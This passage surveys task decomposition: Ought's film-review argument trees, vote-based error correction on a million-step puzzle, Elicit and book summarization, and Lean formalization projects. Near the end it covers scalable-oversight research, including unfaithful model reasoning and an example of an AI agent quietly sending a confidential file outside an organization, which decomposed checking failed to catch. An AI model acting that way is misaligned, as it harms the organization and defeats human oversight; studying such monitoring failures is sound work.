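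At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates by taking a percentile. For example, if four judges answer 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent. A step passes if its percentile value is above a chosen threshold. A low percentile lets one or two sceptics overrule everyone else, while the 50th percentile is the group's median.

Ought classed a root claim as true only if every step in its tree passed, and as false if any step failed. This rule suits an argument that needs all its steps, but it is too strict when some subclaims only add evidence. It also treats a failed argument as disproof of the claim, whereas a theorem may still be true when Lean rejects a proof of it.

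### Results at each depth

Ought made 51 trees and analysed the 49 in which every step had at least four judgments. The root claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25. Of the 2,722 judgments in total, 1,552 were on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees.

Ought measured three things. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, recall is the share of true claims that the judges' answers led Ought to accept, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Ought cared most about precision, because it most wanted to avoid accepting false claims. Anyone who has to decide whether to accept work from an untrusted source would probably have the same priority. For each depth, Ought therefore looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80 per cent:

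| Tree | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The depth-0 and depth-1 results add up to 51 trees, although Ought says it restricted the analysis to 49.

Without evidence, the judges could not tell true claims from false ones. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both kinds, and when they had to choose between true and false, they were right on 20 of the 51 claims. Any success at the other depths therefore came from the arguments and rebuttals, not from guessing what Ebert was likely to write.

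The weakest step in each depth-2 tree gives the clearest sign that the method detects something. At the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates, nine of the 25 trees for false claims had a step below 25 per cent, compared with one of the 24 trees for true claims. If the two kinds of tree were equally likely to have such a step, a gap that large would occur about one time in a hundred. Even so, most of the trees for false claims had no step that weak.

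### Why the headline figures are weak evidence

An accuracy of 0.69 means 34 of the 49 verdicts were correct. Rejecting every claim unread would have been correct for 25. Part of the difference may come from Ought choosing the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, since it picked the pair that worked best on the same trees it reported. Ought had set a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but decided that the new experiment differed too much for that threshold to be useful.

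The depth-0 results show that this kind of fitting can produce perfect precision by itself. The judges had no evidence at depth 0 and performed at chance, but Ought still found a setting where only two claims passed and both were true.

At depth 2, the best setting was the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23 per cent. With so few judges per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate anyone gave. Each tree received about 32 judgments on average, so a single very sceptical judge could make a true claim fail. A step with many judges was also more likely to fail than an equally sound step with few, and Ought had not fixed the number of judges per step.

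Other settings gave much worse results on the same judgments. The first row below is the best setting for depth 2, and the other three are Ought's examples of how much the choice of setting matters. The counts in those three rows are calculated from the rates Ought gives.

| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.69 |
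| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.55 |

The third row is slightly inconsistent. Ought writes that nine false claims passed at this setting, and it names nine trees in its list of causes. But its precision of 0.60 and accuracy of 0.59 imply eight, since nine would make both figures 0.57. Either way, about a third of the false claims passed.

The sample is also small. The precision of 0.91 means that ten of the eleven accepted claims were true, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 59 per cent to nearly 100, without accounting for the fitting. Depth-2 judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than depth-1 judges. Ought says its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly. Some depth-2 judges also had more text to read, up to 400 characters of subclaims compared with 200 characters of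 quotes at depth 1, although part of the extra was template text.

This matters because the case for decomposition is that more splitting should help. If people judge a claim just as well from a few quotes, the subclaims only add work. The choice of claims should have favoured depth 2, because Ought told the experts to write claims that depth-2 trees would support best. The same employees wrote the claims and the trees, and they knew the purpose of the experiment.

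Much of the instability arose because judges' estimates for the same step often varied widely. The judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate for most steps was above 50 per cent even when the expert had written the claim to be false. This is why Ought had to give so much weight to the sceptics. Some true claims convinced nearly everyone, but no false claim looked false to nearly everyone. Ought took the disagreement as a sign that the task was unclear and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

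Ought also had too few participants to give each of them only one step per tree, so a person could judge a step after seeing another part of the same argument. Ought asked people whether this had influenced them and discarded the judgments of those who said yes.

### High-school activists

Ought reviewed each mistake made at the setting with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. One false claim that passed was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it by quoting Ebert, who wrote that the "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and that the film "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Ebert was being rude about immature people in their twenties, but a judge who saw only the quotes could reasonably think he meant teenagers.

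Ought describes the pattern with probabilities. Let S be the claim, q the quote and t the full text of the review, and write P(S | q) for the probability of S given q. In many of the trees:

```text
P(S | q)     >  0.6
P(S | q, t)  <  0.1
```

"65 per cent" is a sensible answer from a judge who sees q. The step is not locally checkable, so adding more judges would produce much the same answer.

Rebuttals were meant to supply the missing context, but the second expert had only 200 characters. Ought found that a quote of perhaps 300 characters would sometimes have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was spread over a review of around 5,000 characters. For example, Ebert's review mentions that one of the activists is a college graduate, but neither this nor any other short passage settles how old the others are.

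Ought proposed letting the second expert write their own claim, such as "the activists are adults", supported by several quotes and open to rebuttal. A judge could then weigh that claim against the misleading quotes, and other judges could check the claim. This fix makes the tree larger, and it works only if the second expert notices the problem and can prove the point from short quotes.

### The film banned in China

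Another tree concerned a film that China had banned. The root claim was that the reviewer is glad the film's political statement reached the world despite the ban. The expert gave four subclaims, here in shortened form:

- The reviewer emphasizes the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasizes the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes the film's politically charged reception.
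- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

All four can be true while the root claim is false. Three are about the film's politics and one is about the reviewer's excitement, but none connects the two, and the judges overlooked this gap. The reviewer was actually excited that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history.

The root claim and the subclaims were on the screen together, so the judges could have found the error by reading closely, and missing context doesn't explain the failure. Their task was like `omega`'s when it had to get from "2 divides m" and "6 divides m" to "12 divides m". But `omega` has to construct a proof and fails if there isn't one, whereas a reader can move from "the film" to "the film's political statement" without noticing that the subject has changed.

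The second expert had read the review and could have explained the problem in one sentence, but the rules allowed only quotes. The problem was a gap between two sentences that someone at Ought had written, so the expert could not point it out by quoting Ebert.

### Where the errors entered

The banned film example contains an error of sufficiency, and the high-school activists example contains an error in a leaf. Ought counts both kinds in one category, missing evidence that judges overlooked, which covers root claims that their subclaims don't support and subclaims that their quotes don't support. Of the nine trees for false claims that passed, Ought lists this cause in eight, overly complex steps also in eight, and ambiguous or figurative language in three. A tree could have several causes.

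Leaves also caused problems for true claims. Ought rejected 12 of the 24 true claims at this setting, and in six of those cases the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. For example, a paragraph in one review on Ebert's website describes the everyday humiliations of a woman called Ruth, including a stranger spoiling the plot of the novel she is reading. The paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable, but no single sentence reveals much about whether the film is good, so an expert has no strong short quote to support the claim "the reviewer likes the film".

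In three of the 12 trees, a subclaim was more specific than the argument needed. The earlier split of "12 divides m" into "3 divides m" and "8 divides m" was similarly stronger than the theorem required. Under Ought's rule, one such subclaim was enough for a true claim to be rejected, even though the remaining evidence might have supported it.

A formula combined the judgments, so no person could drop or misread one, but the results depended heavily on the formula's settings. With the same judgments, replacing the 25th percentile and 50 per cent with the 1st percentile and 23 per cent cut the number of accepted false claims from eight to one. In a proof assistant, every step either passes or fails, and there is no such setting.

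Some apparent errors came from the labels used as correct answers. Each label was based only on one expert's confidence after reading a review. Ought later thought that three of the nine false claims were not necessarily false, and that the truth of five of the 12 rejected true claims was ambiguous. Ought proposed having several people check every root claim before anyone built a tree for it.

### The larger trees that never appeared

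Ought wanted to show that accuracy rises with tree depth, and that a depth-5 tree can settle a wider range of claims than a depth-2 tree. It hoped that people with no knowledge of a field would eventually spot-check experts' arguments about whole collections of books.

Under the rule that one weak step is enough to reject a claim, deeper trees need much more reliable judgments. If every claim has three subclaims, a depth-2 tree has 4 steps and a depth-5 tree has 121. If sound steps pass 80 per cent of the time, independently, a true claim with four steps passes 41 per cent of the time, about the recall that Ought measured at its best setting. With 121 steps, even a pass rate of 99 per cent per step would let through only 30 per cent of true claims. Splitting more finely would have to make steps so much easier to judge that this outweighed their growing number, and there is little sign of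 this in the study between depths 1 and 2.

Ought never reported a test of larger trees. Evans (2020) announced the study on the web forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Around 2023, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI alignment, asked in a comment whether this was Ought's final report on the subject. He found the results inconclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments, and what that implied for AI safety methods based on factored cognition. His comment was still the only one on the post in September 2025.

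In Ought's *AMA*, an online question session in August 2022, co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller recalled that "choosing the right task felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism". Ought could have divided up reasoning about essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, the researchers could not easily tell whether decomposition itself was the problem or a simpler task would have tested it more fairly. Their findings seemed brittle and heavily dependent on the task, and Stuhlmüller doubted they would carry over to real use.

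This explains the change of direction better than it answers Wei Dai's second question. Because the experiment leaves both explanations open, it is weak evidence either for or against factored cognition. It does count against the hope that ordinary readers with short instructions would reliably spot a bad step as long as the step was small. Several of the bad steps fitted on one screen, and most of the people who read them still missed the error.

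After the study, Ought turned to forecasting and then to Elicit, its research assistant. It released its next resources on factored cognition in September 2022: a software library and a tutorial for writing programs that split tasks among language models. Stuhlmüller described Elicit as the natural continuation of the experiments with people, because language models could now do the subtasks.

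## Language models doing the subtasks

Ought's question trees stalled because a person had to answer every question in them. Language models largely remove that obstacle, since they can answer thousands of subquestions in minutes. But each subquestion still has to come with the context needed to answer it. A few lines of text are enough for some tasks but not others. For example, a model that sees only one paragraph of a paper on a medical trial can interpret that paragraph correctly and still give the wrong answer about how researchers ran the trial.

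### Questions that stand alone

In their 2018 experiments with iterated amplification, Christiano and colleagues used five tasks whose subquestions stand alone:

- following one item through many repetitions of the same reordering of up to 64 items;
- finding the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables;
- adding up a function over every input that matches a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*;
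- finding the distance between two points in a network;
- finding the root of the tree that contains a given point.

The first task is like tracking a card through a machine that shuffles 64 cards in exactly the same way every time. Suppose the question is where the card in place x ends up after 13 shuffles. The hand-written algorithm that stood in for a person asks where the card is after 6 shuffles, then where a card starting from that new place would be after 6 more, and finally looks up the effect of one last shuffle. If σ(x) is the place to which one shuffle moves the card in place x, and σ^k means k shuffles, the whole decomposition is:

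```text
σ^(2k)(x)    =  σ^k(σ^k(x))
σ^(2k+1)(x)  =  σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))
```

Every subquestion consists of a starting place and a number of shuffles. A model that is shown how the machine shuffles can answer from these alone, without the original question about 13 shuffles. During training, the model could first answer questions about two and three shuffles, which take only lookups, then four to seven, and after five such stages up to 63. The model saves work by learning to answer the subquestions directly. If it kept splitting questions until only lookups remained, 13 shuffles would still take 13 lookups.

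This training took about twice as much computation per question as training on correct answers. The model was always less accurate than the group it imitated. The group was slightly less accurate than the model was on questions one stage simpler, because each of the group's answers depended on several of those simpler answers all being right.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Such losses grow quickly with the number of steps. Like the 100 leaves in the earlier example, a chain of 100 steps that are each 99 per cent reliable succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. One remedy is to get three answers for each step and take the majority. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two of the three answers are wrong is:

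```text
3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³  ≈  0.0003
```

The chain then succeeds about 97 per cent of the time, but in a chain of a million steps, about 300 would still go wrong.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a stricter rule, which collects answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. Let p be the chance that a single answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers are the same. The vote then picks the right answer with probability:

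```text
1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)
```

With p at 99 per cent, the chance that a whole chain succeeds is:

| Rule for each step | 100 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 37% | practically 0 |
| Majority of three | 97% | practically 0 |
| First to lead by 3 | 99.99% | 34% |
| First to lead by 4 | over 99.99% | 99% |

Requiring a lead of three votes takes only slightly more than three answers per step on average, because the answers to most steps are unanimous and only the few other steps need extra votes. The necessary lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

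Voting works only if each vote covers a small part of the task. A vote on a block of 1,000 steps needs several answers that get every step right, and a model that is 99 per cent accurate on each step produces such an answer about once in 23,000 attempts. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed rises exponentially with the size of the block. This is a strong argument for splitting a task into very small pieces, provided that each piece can be done on its own.

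### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues tested their method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests they cite, leading models asked for the full list of moves usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

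In the new system, each call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, proposed one move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the positions of all the disks and a short strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise unless the previous move had moved it, in which case the model should make the only legal move that left it in place. The model returned a move and the new positions, which went into the next prompt. The system discarded any response that was too long or in the wrong format, because both problems tended to accompany confused reasoning, and accepted a move once it had three more votes than any other. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

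Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the same puzzle. They tested whether a model can reliably carry out a known plan, and left finding the plan for later work. In a preliminary experiment, models also chose how to split up multiplications of large numbers. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and about 95 per cent of those with six digits. However, multiplication, like the puzzle, has parts that are easy to state completely. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided this way, or would take too many resources to work out how to divide.

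### When the votes are wrong together

The calculations above assume that errors in repeated answers to the same step are independent. But all the votes come from one model reading one prompt. Suppose a chain has 99 steps that the model always gets right and one on which it gives the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Its average error rate is only 0.6 per cent per step, lower than in the example above. Without voting, the chain succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Taking the majority of three lowers this to 35 per cent, and more votes would lower it further, because voting picks the model's most common answer even when that answer is wrong.

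The Hanoi experiment came close to this problem at step 10,241, which took 18 votes to settle. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one list began with disk 14 and ended with disk 2. Some responses treated disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Errors also coincided at other steps more often than chance would explain. If errors had been independent, the first two answers would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. The actual number was much higher until the system discarded long and misformatted responses, which removed some of these double errors.

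Moving disk 13 onto a peg with disk 2 on top breaks the rules of the puzzle. A few lines of code that test whether a move is legal would have rejected it regardless of how many votes it had, just as Lean rejects a bad proof. Answers to questions about documents can rarely be checked this way.

### Looking in the wrong paragraph

Ought later applied language models to questions of this kind. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) tried to answer questions about randomized controlled trials, medical studies in which researchers assign patients to treatments at random. One task was to determine from a trial's published paper whether the trial had used a placebo, or dummy treatment, and if so to describe it. Elicit split this task into two steps. One program picked the most relevant paragraph, and a language model answered from it.

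This method described the placebo correctly in 5 of 20 trials. In nearly all the failures, the first step picked a paragraph that didn't contain the answer. The second step could then do what its prompt asked and report that the excerpt didn't mention a placebo. Repeating the second step and taking a vote would not have helped.

Reppert and colleagues repaired such programs with a method they call iterated decomposition. Developers start with a simple split, run it on papers for which they know the answers, and inspect the intermediate steps to find where each error began. They improve the failing step, for example by splitting it further or giving it more context, and run the program again. For placebos, the researchers ranked the paragraphs and gave the model several of the best ones, since the details were often scattered through the paper. Accuracy on papers set aside for testing rose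 to 65 per cent, compared with 30 per cent when they put the paper into the prompt without selecting paragraphs.

A second task was to report how well the patients in each group had stuck to their treatment. Accuracy over 135 groups rose from 53 to 70 per cent. The papers gave this information for only 56 of the groups, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored 59 per cent, more than the original program did. The original program wrongly answered "not mentioned" 51 times, each time because it had picked an unhelpful paragraph. It would have reached 77 per cent if it had been given the right paragraphs and nothing else had changed. On QASPER, a set of questions about papers on language processing, the same approach raised accuracy from 38 to 69 per cent.

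These gains came mostly from giving a step the context it lacked. They are good evidence that developers can debug a decomposition when they know the correct answers. Someone who asks about a new paper doesn't have those answers, so they can read the intermediate steps but have no way to know which one to doubt. For example, "The excerpt does not mention a placebo" looks sound to anyone who sees only the excerpt, even if the paper mentions one elsewhere.

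### Summaries of summaries

Two years earlier, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had tried a much larger decomposition in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels, although the model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A simple program cut each book into pieces. The model summarized every piece, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book.

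The main gain was cheaper supervision, because a person could write or judge a summary of one passage, or of several short summaries, without reading the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same kind of training data for whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example. Readers could also use the tree of summaries to trace an isolated fact in the final summary back to the text.

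The summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5 per cent of books. They often left out important details or missed the broader context. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, by a version of the model trained only to imitate human examples, introduces a woman called Laura with aggressive breast cancer and then moves straight to Middle East policy. Laura may well belong in a summary of the passage about her, but someone who had read the whole book would probably have left her out.

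A passage late in a book can be hard to understand alone, so Wu and colleagues added summaries of earlier parts to the prompt. Those summaries can explain who a character is, but they can't show which details will matter later. If a gun hangs on the wall in chapter two and someone fires it in chapter thirty, a summary of chapter two can reasonably omit the gun, and whoever combines the summaries can't recover that detail from them.

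### Keeping context away from a step

Removing context can also help, because some of it is misleading. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). "Faithfulness" here means that a model's written reasoning actually leads to its answer, not the agreement between formal and informal statements described earlier.

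The study compared four ways of answering 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. In the simplest, the model saw some worked examples and then answered directly. In chain of thought, it wrote out its reasoning before answering. In factored decomposition, it wrote subquestions, such as when each band formed, and answered each one in a separate prompt that left out the original question. A final prompt gave it the original question and all the subanswers. Chain-of-thought decomposition also used subquestions but kept everything in one prompt.

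Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested how much the answers depended on the written reasoning. In one test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 79.7% | – | 16.6 points |
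| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Factored decomposition was about four points less accurate than chain of thought, but the model relied more on its written steps, and the user's suggestion misled it less than half as often. This protection seems to come from separating the prompts, since putting the subquestions in a single prompt made the model even easier to mislead. The suggestion could still influence the last step, where the prompt included the original question again.

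This trade-off is useful for checking, because inspecting a chain of reasoning is of little value if the model would give the same answer after someone corrupted the chain. But an answer that depends on its steps can still depend on bad ones. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the original question, and then repeated them instead of adding the missing information. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, from the generation of Claude 1.3, so the size of the trade-off may be quite different today.

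### Right parts, wrong whole

A model can also answer every subquestion correctly and get the original question wrong. For example, it may correctly answer that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, but answer "Paramore" when asked which band formed first. Reppert and colleagues report that Ofir Press and his co-authors named this the compositionality gap in 2022. Press and his co-authors defined the gap as the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose subquestions it all gets right, and found it to be around 40 per cent.

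The two dates are enough to determine which band is older, and the model gets both right, but it fails to combine them. A proof assistant has no such gap because it applies lemmas mechanically. Press and his co-authors found that writing out a chain of thought narrowed the gap for language models, and that having the model ask and answer follow-up questions narrowed it further.

### People sharing subtasks with current models

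The document studies used models from 2021 to 2023, which could read little text at a time. Current models can read a long paper in one go, so there is no longer much need to split a task to fit the text into a prompt. A remaining reason to split tasks is to make the work easier for people to check, and two studies from 2026 tested whether subtasks help with checking.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks, answer them and rate its confidence in each answer. People answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80 per cent, and the model combined everything into a final answer. The study collected people's answers only for the questions on which the model was least sure. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 10 points on factual questions that require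 a search, and 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard academic questions. The samples were small. Humanity's Last Exam contributed only about 15 questions, so the 18-point gain is at most two or three questions.

Splitting the work into subtasks gave no improvement on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about and missed whether the AI in it was acting deceptively. If an AI agent reads a confidential file, compresses a folder and sends an email, each action may look routine. A person has to connect them to notice that the agent has sent the file outside the organization.

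In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues tried to correct this in a larger study of 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI. Their assistant, a Gemini model, stated the overall objective, explained why each subtask mattered to it and pointed to the supporting context. It could also split unresolved subtasks again. Groups of three people reached 64.5 per cent accuracy with this help and 62.5 per cent without it.

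Despite that small gain, people's accuracy fell where checking matters most. On questions that Gemini got wrong working alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2 per cent without help to 21.8 per cent with it. On questions that Gemini got right, their accuracy rose by 11.5 points. When people judged detailed plans for unsafe actions by an AI agent, their accuracy fell from 89.7 to 84.9 per cent. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so they don't establish that the assistance caused the changes.

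The assistant's design is a plausible explanation. On one set of questions about different cultures, it had already filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of working out their own. It measured its confidence by answering each subtask several times and counting how many answers agreed. A mistake the model makes every time therefore gets full confidence and reaches the person as a suggested answer.

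## Large formalization projects with many contributors

Mathematicians using Lean have divided work far more successfully than Ought's volunteers did. Between 2020 and 2025, three groups completed large projects by splitting them into pieces that one or a few people could prove. The largest group had over fifty people.

### A theorem too large for its author's memory

In December 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged users of proof assistants to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved about "liquid vector spaces". The theorem supports a new foundation for parts of geometry and analysis, and Scholze thought it might be his most important. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that he was not entirely sure of the written proof. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, quote him as saying he was "essentially unable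 to keep all the objects in my 'RAM'". The proof draws on several distant fields, including category theory, analysis and convex geometry, so a referee would have had the same trouble.

Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz led the formalization, which became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment and ended on 14 July 2022. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) names 18 people who worked on it, including the two leaders, and credits Scholze with mathematical support throughout.

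The group kept the project manageable with `sorry`, which in Lean can stand for a missing definition as well as a missing proof. One of the examples Commelin and Topaz give is a single line:

```lean
instance : abelian (Condensed Ab) := sorry
```

This line states that objects called condensed abelian groups form an abelian category, which means that a standard set of tools works on them. Once someone had typed it, everyone else could use those tools, although nobody had proved the statement. Someone could then replace the one `sorry` with six smaller ones for different people to fill. Commelin and Topaz write that contributors no longer had to remember, or even understand, the whole project's context to work on one of these targets.

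The same separation helped when the plan changed. Partway through, the contributors needed a more general version of Ext, a construction that assigns a group to a pair of objects. Proofs that used only the stated properties of Ext could stay unchanged, and Lean would report an error in any that broke because they relied on its old definition. Relay players who rewrote a function had no such list of what else needed fixing.

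### Blueprints

A blueprint is an informal proof written for the people who will formalize it. It splits the proof into numbered definitions and lemmas, explains each lemma in prose, and records which earlier statements each one uses. Software that Patrick Massot developed in 2020 links every statement to its Lean version and draws a dependency graph, in which arrows connect each statement to those that rely on it and colours show which are finished. A contributor can pick an unfinished lemma and prove it before the lemmas it depends on are proved.

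The formalization of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in 2023 used this approach extensively. Roughly, the conjecture is that a set whose pairs of elements have unusually few different sums must be close to a very regular set. For example, pairs of different numbers from 1 to 10 have only 17 different sums, from 3 to 19, whereas pairs from ten numbers picked at random from a large range usually have 45. Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao posted a proof on 9 November 2023, and four days later Tao invited volunteers to help formalize it.

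Hartnett reports in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that Yaël Dillies, a PhD student, set up a rough blueprint with 13 sections within a day. Tao then broke the proof into lemmas of about five lines, compared with perhaps twenty in an ordinary paper. On 22 November, he posted a list of 22 open lemmas, and people claimed them by replying. Six days later, he posted another small task, which Kim Morrison finished in 46 minutes. According to Plus Magazine, about thirty people took part, including computer scientists and people who just enjoyed puzzles. Lean accepted the complete proof on 5 December, 22 days after Tao's invitation.

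### How much the contributors needed to know

During the project, Tao (2023) wrote that contributors could prove a lemma "without necessarily fully understanding the global proof structure", while mathematicians who understood that structure could work on the blueprint without knowing how Lean works. In *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*, Tao (2023) added that many contributors seemed to have managed without being in or near the field of additive combinatorics.

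Other participants agreed in the discussion that followed. Floris van Doorn, who had written some of the formal proofs, said the blueprint was detailed enough for an outsider to formalize a single lemma without knowing its place in the larger argument. Rémy Degenne had contributed over 5,000 lines, and thought that none of them concerned the main part of the paper. They were all about entropy, a measure of uncertainty from probability theory, and he could formalize general facts about it without following how the proof applied them to sets and sums.

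These recollections don't show how many people worked this way. Contributors could also see the rest of the proof, whereas people working on Ought's question trees couldn't see the rest of the tree. Anyone who got stuck could read the paper or ask Tao in the public chat. But the recollections show that contributors often didn't need the full argument to do a piece of it correctly.

Contributors still needed a lot of other knowledge. Van Doorn found the formal proofs quite easy to write from the blueprint, "at least for a Lean expert". Someone proving a lemma about entropy has to understand the definition of entropy and know which facts about it are already in Mathlib. This context is written down in a shared library where anyone can look it up, and Lean rejects a proof that misuses it. In Ought's film-review experiment, by contrast, the high-school activists caused trouble because the judges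 needed context that nobody had given them.

### What was left to the organizers

Tao estimated that he wrote only about 5 per cent of the code. He spent most of his time organizing the blueprint and coordinating people. He found this encouraging because it suggested that a mathematician could lead such a project with little skill in Lean, as long as they could state the lemmas.

Stating the lemmas is much of the work, though. Van Doorn thought it was hard to write a proof in enough detail for an outsider to take over one lemma. Massot said vague mathematical understanding had held him back more than technical problems with Lean, which is why a detailed blueprint speeds up formalization so much.

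The blueprint also had mistakes. It sometimes omitted standard hypotheses, such as measurability, a technical condition in probability theory, and parts of the dependency graph were wrong. Tao says all of this was easy to fix. If a lemma lacks a necessary hypothesis, no proof can replace its `sorry`, as with the earlier false lemma that 8 divides n²(n² − 1). The person working on it will get stuck and may find out why. But adding the hypothesis can cause trouble elsewhere, since every proof that uses the lemma must now show that the hypothesis holds. Lean flags each place where this is missing, and someone who knows the larger proof has to decide whether to prove the hypothesis there or change the plan.

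A bad definition is more dangerous, because Lean may accept it without an error. The main theorem of the Liquid Tensor Experiment is that certain Ext groups are zero. Commelin and Topaz point out that malicious contributors could have defined Ext so that it was always zero, which would have made the theorem trivial. A reader can't easily rule this out by reading the definitions, since the theorem depends on several thousand of them.

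The leaders therefore added a collection of examples, also checked in Lean, that show the definitions behaving as mathematicians expect. One of them is

```text
Ext¹(ℤ/nℤ, ℤ/nℤ) ≅ ℤ/nℤ
```

The group on the right has n elements, so it isn't zero when n is greater than 1. A definition of Ext that always gave zero would therefore fail this test, though a subtler mistake might still pass. Commelin and Topaz present the examples as good evidence for faithfulness, and compare the reasoning to concluding that something is a duck because it looks, swims and quacks like one.

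### A project with no proof to follow

Scholze and Tao both started with a complete proof, so most of the intermediate steps already existed. The Equational Theories Project, which Tao announced in September 2024, had no such proof. Its goal was to determine which simple algebraic laws imply which others.

A law here is an identity such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, where ◇ can be any operation that combines two elements of a set into one. The project covered the 4,694 laws that use ◇ at most four times, which gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications. For example, the commutative law might imply the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z, but it doesn't, because taking the average of two numbers is commutative and not associative. Averaging 0 and 0 and then averaging the result with 4 gives 2, whereas averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

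A single operation can refute many implications. If it satisfies 1,000 of the laws and violates the other 3,694, it refutes 3,694,000 implications, because no law in the first group can imply any law in the second. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project* that 524 operations on sets of at most four elements refuted 13.6 million implications. If law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, so only 10,657 of the roughly 8.2 million true implications needed a direct proof.

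More than fifty people contributed. Organizers posted tasks, and a script let only one person claim each. When someone submitted a proof, Lean checked it automatically and other people reviewed it before it entered the project. The group settled over 99 per cent of the implications within days, and had 238 left after a month. It finished on 14 April 2025.

Bolan and colleagues say that contributors could work on a few implications with a single technique, without understanding or relying on anyone else's work. Many of the informal proofs contained serious errors, and many other proofs came from automated theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs. With Lean, the project could combine work from all these sources without first deciding whom or what to trust. Earlier online collaborations had needed a moderator to check every contribution by hand, which would have been impossible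 with 22 million statements.

The project is weaker evidence that people can find good decompositions, because its question was already divided into millions of yes-or-no questions. One of the hardest was showing that law 1729 doesn't imply law 817. This took several people several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean, and they revised both the blueprint and the formal proof repeatedly.

The project also did part of the combining outside Lean. It formalized the 10,657 direct proofs and 586,925 refutations, and ordinary programs derived the other 21 million or so results from them by chaining implications and reversing the order of the operation. The rules are simple and the programs are probably right, but Lean wouldn't detect a bug in them. Bolan and colleagues say that a single Lean theorem could in principle cover all the results.

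### Why this went better than the relay

The players in Ought's longest relay each had ten minutes to understand an inherited program, and one faulty line survived to the end. Someone proving a lemma in Lean inherits exact statements and doesn't have to read the proofs behind them. Their mistakes are also much less likely to spread. Degenne said that without automatic checks, a person could change a file and unknowingly break ten others that depended on it. The checks let contributors see and fix such problems before the project accepted the change.

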